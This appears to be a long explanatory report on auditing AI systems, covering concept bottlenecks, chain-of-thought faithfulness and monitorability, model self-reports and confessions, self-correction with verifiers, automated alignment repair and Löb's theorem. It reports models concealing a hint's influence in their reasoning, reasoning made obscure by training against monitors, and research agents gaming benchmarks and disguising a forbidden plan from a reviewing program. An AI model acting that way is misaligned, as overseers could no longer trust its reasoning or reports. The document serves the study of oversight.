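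The concepts come from an extra component near the end of the network. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes it as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside description, reports 33,732 concepts with readable labels, including "law", "medicine" and "humor".

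A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the component to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the step that computes token scores. If that is right, and the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, the score for a token is a sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \epsilon,$$

where $w$ is the token's row in the matrix and $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ with direction $d_i$. Anyone with the weights could then calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. With an ordinary autoencoder, the features describe only an approximation of what the model computes. Here they would be part of the computation.

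Information could also bypass the named concepts through $\epsilon$, another term in the sum. The software documentation from Guide Labs lists $\epsilon$ as a small correction term that makes the reconstruction more accurate. Even a small term could matter, since a small share of the activations mattered a lot in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment. Information could also pass through a named concept without matching its label. In the XOR network, the exact value of $u$ contained more information than either label described, and the strength of "law" could likewise contain more than how closely a text relates to law.

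A list of active concepts also doesn't show how the layers before the bottleneck computed them. For example, a loan model might reject an applicant because the concept "unreliable borrower" is active. If the earlier layers activated that concept because of the applicant's surname, the loan officer would see an accurate breakdown of the last step but miss the discrimination. The company separately claims that it can trace outputs to the prompt, and that tracing would have to reveal the surname's influence.

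The forum post makes a related objection. As its author understands the method, training rewards the model for activating concepts that match labels supplied by people. This could teach the model to display plausible concepts that have no real effect on its decisions. The post gives no experimental evidence for this argument.

The claims about Steerling-8B's tracing and performance are the company's own. Outsiders can run the model, as Classmethod did on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. They could test the claims by setting $\epsilon$ to zero and measuring how much worse the predictions become, or by changing one concept at a time and comparing the effect with the concept's label. Repeating the training would be harder because the release doesn't include the training code.

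### Why failing to find a mechanism proves little

It is easier to show that a mechanism exists than to rule one out. To show that a surname affects the refund assistant, a researcher needs only one email in which changing the activations for the surname, and nothing else, changes the decision. That establishes an effect, even if the researcher describes the mechanism wrongly. Showing that surnames never matter would require covering every email and every way the activations could represent a name, which no number of failed searches can do.

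In a study by Gurnee and colleagues, a tool clearly missed a mechanism. They gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal width to continue. It broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their width in some form. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared throughout the passage, and the same swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". Someone who had looked only at the first task might have concluded that the model doesn't count characters.

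In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows mostly noise, perhaps because the model has nothing there that it could put into words, or because the method doesn't work that early. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that the change after those layers is real, but they can't rule out that the method fails in the early ones. The lens can also identify only concepts that are a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together.

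An auditor looking for harmful intentions faces the same difficulty, and the behaviour may also have become routine. Gurnee and colleagues state that not all strategic or misaligned reasoning has to pass through the J-space. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour enough might carry it out the way it breaks lines, with nothing visible in the lens.

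## Is a model's written reasoning an audit trail?

Many vendors call a product auditable because it stores the model's chain of thought, the steps the model writes before each answer. When the refund assistant turns down a request, for example, the stored trace might read: "The order is 45 days old and the limit is 30 days, so no refund is due." An auditor can read this in seconds without the tools from the previous section. But the trace is itself an output of the model, and it may leave out or misstate what led to the decision.

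### Why the text can differ from the computation

Training doesn't usually reward a model for accurately describing how it reached an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers mostly train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers, whatever the chain of thought contains. Models also learn from human writing what a sensible explanation looks like, so they can produce one that has little to do with how they reached the answer.

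Much of a model's computation happens in activations that never become text. For each token, even GPT-2 small computes 768 numbers in every layer, whereas choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 records at most 17 bits. Attention lets the model use these activations when it computes later tokens, so a customer's surname could affect a decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

### Planting a hint

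A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers normally can't check this because they don't know the real reason for an answer, so in hint experiments they supply one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then count how often the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

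Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints that change their answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training rewarded answers that exploited hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

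Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and together they changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option.

| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers where the reasoning admitted the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
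| The question's attached data list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, with models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly and counted admissions more generously. The results depend heavily on what counts as an admission: with another automatic classifier, the average for the same answers was 82.6%. Some answers may also have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, so the model would have had no use of the hint to admit.

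Storing only the answers would lose most of the admissions. In a cruder keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026), tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It used only questions that a model could answer correctly at least half the time, so that the model had less reason to rely on the hint. It measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong option without mentioning it, minus how often the model picked the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron to 38 for GPT-5.5.

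Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) detects it through contradictions, such as a model that argues for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether changing part of a prompt changes the decision. It reports cases in which the reasoning contains no false reason but omits an important part of the decision.

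### Faithfulness and monitorability

For many purposes, a chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful. Its monitorability is how well a person or another program can use it to detect a given kind of behaviour. A chain of thought could omit most of the computation behind a refund decision and still reveal every attempt at fraud. It could also describe the computation accurately but in terms too compressed for anyone to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters).

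A common way to score a monitor is to multiply the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero. One that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

A monitor can detect a hint's influence only if the hint has a real effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore collects 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without. It uses some responses to find the questions where the hint has a clear effect and others to calculate the score, because using the same responses for both would favour effects exaggerated by chance.

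A monitorability score applies only to the behaviours tested. A monitor that reliably detects a model cheating on coding tests may still miss that a customer's surname influenced a refund decision.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why chains of thought can be informative. A model may have a habit of writing out its reasoning, or it may be unable to do the task without writing it out.

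The second reason follows from the structure of a transformer. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result computed in a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written token. A model therefore has to write down some intermediate results when a task has a long enough sequence of dependent steps. This is promising for safety because the most dangerous actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably take a lot of planning. Models that misbehave have often written openly about it, with phrases like "Let's hack".

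This argument doesn't prove that a monitor will find the harmful part of the reasoning. The text has to contain some of the reasoning, but the rest could be in the activations. A model could also, in principle, use ordinary words with private meanings. Some harmful acts take little reasoning. For example, the refund assistant wouldn't need to write out any reasoning to treat one surname worse than another.

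Dhoot and colleagues tested the argument with hints that a model had to work out. For example, with letters numbered from A = 0, a hint might give the answer as the remainder when $X + D$ is divided by 4. Since $23 + 3 = 26$, the remainder is 2, which means option C. For most models, silent use of such hints fell close to the no-hint baseline. GPT-5.5's excess over that baseline dropped from 38 percentage points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but almost always openly.

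These results support the argument, although the experiment can't show whether a model was unable to use the hint without writing out its reasoning or was less willing to use it after working it out. The difficulty also depended on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared accuracy with and without written reasoning on puzzles that asked for the remainder of a product of large numbers. These puzzles are easier than they look because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A company therefore can't assume that a task that forces one model to write down its reasoning will force the next model to do so.

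Models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have worked silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit and that different training could remove it.

### What makes the text less informative

Training on the reasoning text itself is the best-known danger. If a developer penalises the refund assistant whenever its chain of thought mentions a surname, the assistant may stop using surnames, or it may keep using them without mentioning them. Dhoot and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training against a monitor could make the reasoning obscure while the bad behaviour continued.

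Training a model's answers to look good can also indirectly affect its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing the reasoning to users may lead developers to train it to look safe. Vendors who sell readable reasoning as a feature have the same incentive.

Dhoot and colleagues tracked concealment through the training of OLMo-3, whose developers publish intermediate versions. After the stage in which it imitates example solutions, the model followed a simple hint in 19% of cases and concealed the hint's influence in 43% of those. It often worked out the right answer, pointed out that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage trained it to favour the better of two answers. It then followed the hint in only 15% of cases but concealed the influence in 57% of those, often by reworking its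 argument to reach the hinted answer. The study covers only one family of models, but it shows that training can make a model less likely to follow a hint while making the remaining cases harder to spot.

A new architecture could also let a model do more computation before it writes anything. Looped models pass their activations through the same layers several times for each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, doubled the number of passes in a small looped model from four to eight. This lowered its monitorability score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8% when the model was told to conceal a hint. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

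### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI treats the model's own good behaviour as the main safeguard and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". It concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

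Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, but monitorability also fell under ordinary conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is mostly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out what a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. The drop mostly disappears when the chains of thought are longer. It persists in some tests, including one on health questions in which a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers but Astra gave a seemingly independent reason in its chain of thought. In that test, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

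The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, without any written reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If Astra's figure is even roughly right, it can now do many more tasks without writing its reasoning down.

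OpenAI's customer interface supplies summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and the institute also found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Even a customer that stored everything it received would have had large gaps in its records.

Some worry that competition will make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a new architecture. In the article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability and warned that other developers might go further even if OpenAI does not.

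### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also ask the assistant whether it treats customers differently because of their names. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that the auditor would learn almost nothing from the reply. When researchers described a situation and asked models how they would behave, the correlation between the models' answers and their actual behaviour was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general predicted a model's behaviour better (0.16) than asking about the model itself.

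Models have some access to their own activations. To test this, researchers add the activations for a concept, such as "all caps", to a running model and ask whether it detects anything unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the addition and named the concept, though it may have invented other details in its reports. Detection varies widely between concepts, and 258 of the 500 in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) had a detection rate below 32%.

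The answer can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a model with 32 billion parameters reported only 0.3% of such additions by default, even though its activations contained a clear signal. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by just 0.6 percentage points. Without the document, a "no" from this model would have been very weak evidence that nothing had been added.

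Developers can train models to report their own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those numbers but got the word counts wrong, then admitted this in the confession.

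In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The rate among violations alone is higher. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, such as a model not realising that it had made a mistake, and describes the work as a proof of concept.

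One commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that training models to confess will keep working as models improve. When a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report can be as hard as checking the original answer. The model that scores confessions has the same difficulty, so training may reward a false "all clear" whenever the scoring model misses the problem.

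### What a stored trace proves

A complete log that nobody can alter unnoticed proves that a particular version of the assistant wrote certain words at a certain time, but only if the company stores the prompt, the actions that followed, and either the raw text or a summary clearly labeled as a summary.

The written reasoning may also contain claims that an auditor can check against other records. If the order database shows that the order was 45 days old, the decision complied with the 30-day limit, but this doesn't prove that the order's age caused the decision. To test whether the surname affected the decision, the auditor could run the same request many times with different surnames and compare the results. This requires the prompt and the model but not the written reasoning.

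If a trace contains a remark that the customer's name looked suspicious, the auditor has a specific lead to follow. But names may have influenced the model even if its traces never mention them, just as a mechanism may exist in the activations even if a search fails to find it.

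## Can a model be proved to correct its own mistakes?

The refund company's brochure also called its assistant self-correcting. The term could mean that a model revises an answer before anyone acts on it, that further training repairs a fault in its behaviour, or that a system rewrites itself and certifies the new version. Computer scientists have proved that wrong answers from some programs can be corrected, but the proof needs a mathematical structure that most questions to a language model don't have.

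### Programs that correct themselves

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from an unreliable program. Suppose a program $P$ should compute a linear function, which means that $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. One example is $f(x) = 7x$ modulo 101, the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 101. The program is wrong on 10% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To find $f(x)$ for a particular $x$, one picks a random number $r$ and computes

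$$P(x+r) - P(r).$$

If both calls are right, the result is $f(x+r) - f(r) = f(x)$. With $x = 5$ and $r = 40$, for example, the calls should return 12 and 78. Their difference is −66, which equals 35 modulo 101, and $7 \times 5$ is also 35.

Since $r$ is random, $r$ and $x + r$ are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. Each call is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time, and the result is wrong at most 20% of the time. This holds even if $x$ is an input on which $P$ always fails. One then repeats the calculation with 15 independent choices of $r$ and takes the majority result. This can be wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 results are wrong, which has a probability of at most

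$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{15-k} \;\approx\; 0.4\%.$$

With 63 choices, the probability is below one in a million.

The guarantee covers every $x$, but it assumes that $P$ doesn't change between calls and is wrong on at most 10% of inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also devised a test that helps check the second assumption. It compares $P(x+y)$ with $P(x) + P(y)$ for random $x$ and $y$. If the two values rarely differ, $P$ agrees with some linear function on most inputs. That function could be the wrong one, though, since a program that always returns 0 passes the test.

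The method works because one can calculate the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. Matrix multiplication and polynomials have the same property. But for the question "is this refund due?", there is no known way to combine a customer's email with random emails so that one can work out the answer for the original from the answers for the combinations.

Asking a model the same question 15 times and taking a majority vote is not a substitute. If the model gives the same wrong answer to that question in 80% of attempts, the majority will be wrong 99.6% of the time.

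### Models that prove their answers

Some problems have answers that are easy to check, even if nobody can correct them using random inputs. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is right. The verifier is an ordinary, hand-written program for one exactly defined function. It may send the model several queries before it accepts or rejects the answer.

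The verifier must meet two conditions. For every input, there has to be some way to convince it of the right answer. And for every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every possible model,

$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts } y \text{ for } x] \;\le\; s,$$

where $s$ is a small number. A person has to prove both conditions by analysing the verifier. The second condition makes it safe to use an untrusted model, because it holds even for a model that knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

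Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3, because

$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6.$$

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If a model claimed the answer was 12, the verifier would find that 12 doesn't divide 30. If it claimed 3, no proof would work, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. For this verifier, $s = 0$.

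A transformer with 6.3 million parameters learned the task in several ways:

| What the training used | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best model proved 96.0% of its answers on new inputs. The other 4% were mostly correct answers without a valid proof, which the verifier rejected along with the wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the protection against wrong answers holds for every model, while a model's success at convincing the verifier is measured over a distribution of inputs. A user can therefore rely on any answer the verifier accepts, but how often the model produces one is known only as an average over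 that distribution.

A rejection also only detects a mistake. To correct it, the user has to ask again or use another model.

Checking an answer must take less computation than finding it, since otherwise the verifier could compute the answer itself. Someone must also be able to define the right answer exactly. Amit and colleagues had to train a model specifically for their one function, the greatest common divisor, and they leave a general model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work. The greatest common divisor is easy to compute without AI, so the experiment demonstrates the method rather than solving a practical problem.

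### Asking a model to check its own work

Most questions have no such verifier, and the only reviewer may be the model itself. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information about whether the answer was wrong.

Whether this helps depends on how many right answers the model spoils. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after the review is

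$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f,$$

so the review helps only if $(1-a)f$ is greater than $ab$. Suppose the refund assistant is right 95% of the time and its review fixes 30% of its mistakes. This adds 1.5 percentage points. But if the review also breaks more than 1.6% of the right answers, the assistant does worse than it would without a review.

Repeated reviews don't solve this problem. If $f$ and $b$ stay the same, accuracy moves towards $f/(f+b)$, whatever its starting value. With $f = 30\%$ and $b = 5\%$, an assistant that began at 95% would fall towards 86%.

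In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found this kind of decline in the models of the time. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a set of school maths problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but people who use a model to solve problems usually don't have the correct answers already.

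Training can help a model fix more mistakes than it introduces. In 2024, Google DeepMind published SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for improving between its first and second attempts. Without SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%. After SCoRe training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4%, and those two figures were 5.8% and 1.4%. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, also concludes that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction.

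These models are old, and current reasoning models often check and revise their work within the chain of thought. But no theorem bounds $f$ or $b$ for a new kind of question, so the company would have to measure both on its own cases. A model may also fail to notice its mistake, which was the main reason for missed confessions in OpenAI's experiment.

A right final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right either. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used formal tools to check the steps in written reasoning. The tools disproved 39.3% of the steps when the final answer was right and 52.4% when it was wrong. Some of these failures may come from translating the steps into formal logic, which is unreliable. But the figures suggest that a model often reaches right answers through invalid steps, so agreement between two of its answers is weak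 evidence that either argument is valid.

### Loops with an external verifier

An external verifier is a separate program, such as a proof checker or test suite, that checks a model's output. In a repair loop, the model generates an answer, the verifier checks it, and any error message or counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt. The loop ends when an answer passes the check or the system runs out of attempts.

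In an example from Cao and colleagues, Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model reasoning in ordinary language concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob. A solver can refute this by finding scores that fit every statement but put Bob ahead of Diana, such as Alice 10, Bob 8, Diana 5 and Charlie 2. This counterexample gives the model something specific to correct.

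Cao and colleagues trained one model to reason only in ordinary language and another to write formal checks between its steps and read the results. They tested both on 500 questions in each of three areas. The model with checks correctly answered 291 logic questions, compared with 219 for the other model, 243 mathematics questions, compared with 163, and 213 general questions, compared with 166. These gains are large, but the model with checks still got 42% to 57% of the questions wrong, depending on the area.

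The model could be wrong despite the checks because it wrote them itself and was free to draw the final conclusion. A solver can be right about every formula it receives without being given the one the answer depends on. The later reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and proper format, with no separate reward for steps that the solver had proved.

The guarantee is stronger if a sound verifier checks the final output, because it then doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before. This shifts the risk to the specification and the verifier. Repair loops put particular pressure on both, because they keep trying until something passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, independently each time. After 100 bad attempts, the probability that it has accepted at least one is

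$$1 - 0.99^{100} \;\approx\; 63\%.$$

A test suite can fail more systematically, as it did with the key-value store that passed every test without storing its values.

Using a second language model as the verifier doesn't restore the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that such a verifier can reject good answers or miss flawed arguments when a subject is near the limit of the verifier's competence. The study therefore makes no formal claim and only measures how well the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

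### The 4/δ bound

A sound verifier ensures that a repair loop never returns a program that breaks the specification, but the loop might never return anything. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that the loop will finish and gives a formula for how long it should take.

The process has four stages. A language model writes code, the code is compiled, the system finds loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats), and a solver tries to prove the result correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and the system repeats a stage until it succeeds before moving to the next.

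The average number of attempts until the first success is $1/\delta$, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six with a die. With four stages in a row,

$$\text{expected attempts} \;=\; \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} \;=\; \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.5, the loop takes eight attempts on average. The probability that it never finishes is zero for any $\delta$ above zero.

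The mathematics is correct, but the theorem assumes that $\delta$ is above zero, is the same at every stage and doesn't depend on earlier attempts. It derives the number of rounds from this assumption. A customer would want the assumption proved, but the theorem gives no reason to believe that $\delta$ is above zero for a new task.

$\delta$ can be zero for ordinary reasons. There may be no program that meets the specification, or the program may be correct but the solver unable to prove it. The model may also repeat the same mistake on every attempt. An error in an earlier stage can also make a later one fail. If the code from the first stage compiles but has a bug, no valid proof of its correctness exists, so the last stage can never succeed. In the theorem's setup, the work never returns to an earlier stage, so the loop would run forever.

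Dantas and colleagues support their assumption with success rates from other studies, which range from 0.36 to 0.88. One of these rates, 0.479, is the share of a set of theorems that Baldur, a system that writes proofs, proved in a single attempt. This could mean that every theorem had a 47.9% chance of being proved on each attempt, in which case retrying would soon prove them all. It could also mean that Baldur would always succeed on 47.9% of the theorems and never on the rest. Both cases have the same average, but in the second more than half of the loops would never finish.

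Testing can't establish in advance whether $\delta$ is above zero for a particular task. After 100 independent failures, one can say with 95% confidence that $\delta$ is at most about 3%, but it could still be zero. A success shows that $\delta$ was above zero, but only once the stage is finished.

The paper also reports more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached the verified state. Each trial added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without running a language model or a verifier. Together, the trials took about 0.10 seconds of processor time. With $\delta = 0.5$, the average sum was 8.012, against a predicted 8. This confirms that the simulation matches the formula, but it can't show that real repair loops do.

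Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test real language models and that a model's success rate may drift during a task. But they describe their results as strong evidence that the combined system is "statistically guaranteed to self-correct and terminate", as long as $\delta$ stays above zero. A vendor could easily quote the guarantee and leave out the condition.

The same limit appears in training. Amit and colleagues' method of rewarding accepted proofs cannot teach a model that never produces a valid proof, because it updates the model only when the verifier accepts. They therefore started with a model that could already prove some of its answers. Even then, raising its success rate from 40% to 79.3% took four million training iterations.

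### Repairing behaviour by further training

A model that revises one refund decision may make the same mistake on the next email, so a developer has to change its weights to repair its behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find such repairs without human guidance.

They chose ten known failures:

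| Failure | Behaviour to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request that is disguised or reworded |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something it holds to be false when under pressure |
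| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

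For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the new model on three to five benchmarks for that failure. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but couldn't see the test questions.

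The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

If a model went from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, the method closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't win by improving one and neglecting the others.

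For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they reduced almost every failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

This is good evidence of repair, but much of each failure may remain. In sycophancy experiments comparing versions of the set-up, the complete version closed only 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another. The check for side effects covered only general knowledge, school maths and following instructions, and it rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive later training on other tasks.

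The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the flagged methods was among the final results. But the monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the count may miss cheating that this model is bad at recognising.

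In these experiments, a strong model repaired weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the audit isn't an independent test.

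All of these results come from failures that somebody had already identified and could score. They don't prove that a failure is gone, and they don't bound how often it will occur with real customers, whose messages are not random draws from a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, so the agents would have no score to improve. This kind of repair can't begin if the refund assistant develops a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

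### Systems that vouch for their successors

In the most ambitious kind of self-correction, a system rewrites itself and proves that the new version is safe. The simplest case is a verifier that checks its own code. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes that an error in such a verifier could make it wrongly certify itself. For example, a verifier that approves every program also approves itself.

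There is a deeper difficulty even when the verifier has no bugs. Let $T$ be a consistent formal proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". People who trust $T$ believe that $\Box P \to P$, meaning that if $T$ proves a statement, the statement is true. One might expect $T$ to be able to prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it usually can't:

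$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

So $T$ can prove that its proofs of $P$ are trustworthy only if it can already prove $P$. If $T$ could prove that its proofs of a false statement such as $0 = 1$ are trustworthy, it would also prove $0 = 1$.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$". Logicians can construct such sentences in any system that includes arithmetic. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. The argument then has four steps, all of which $T$ can carry out:

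1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ can also prove that it proves $L$, because it can check its own proofs. Combining this with the meaning of $L$, it proves $P$. So $\Box L \to \Box P$.
2. By assumption, $\Box P \to P$. So $\Box L \to P$.
3. But this is exactly what $L$ means, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $L$, it can prove $\Box L$. Step 2 then gives $P$.

Now imagine a system that takes an action only when $T$ proves that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. To approve the successor in general, it would have to prove, for every action $a$,

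$$\Box(a \text{ is safe}) \;\to\; a \text{ is safe}.$$

An AI system that designs a successor may need to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that the original system can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to examine each of the successor's actions in advance, but a successor is meant to handle cases that the original hasn't examined. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

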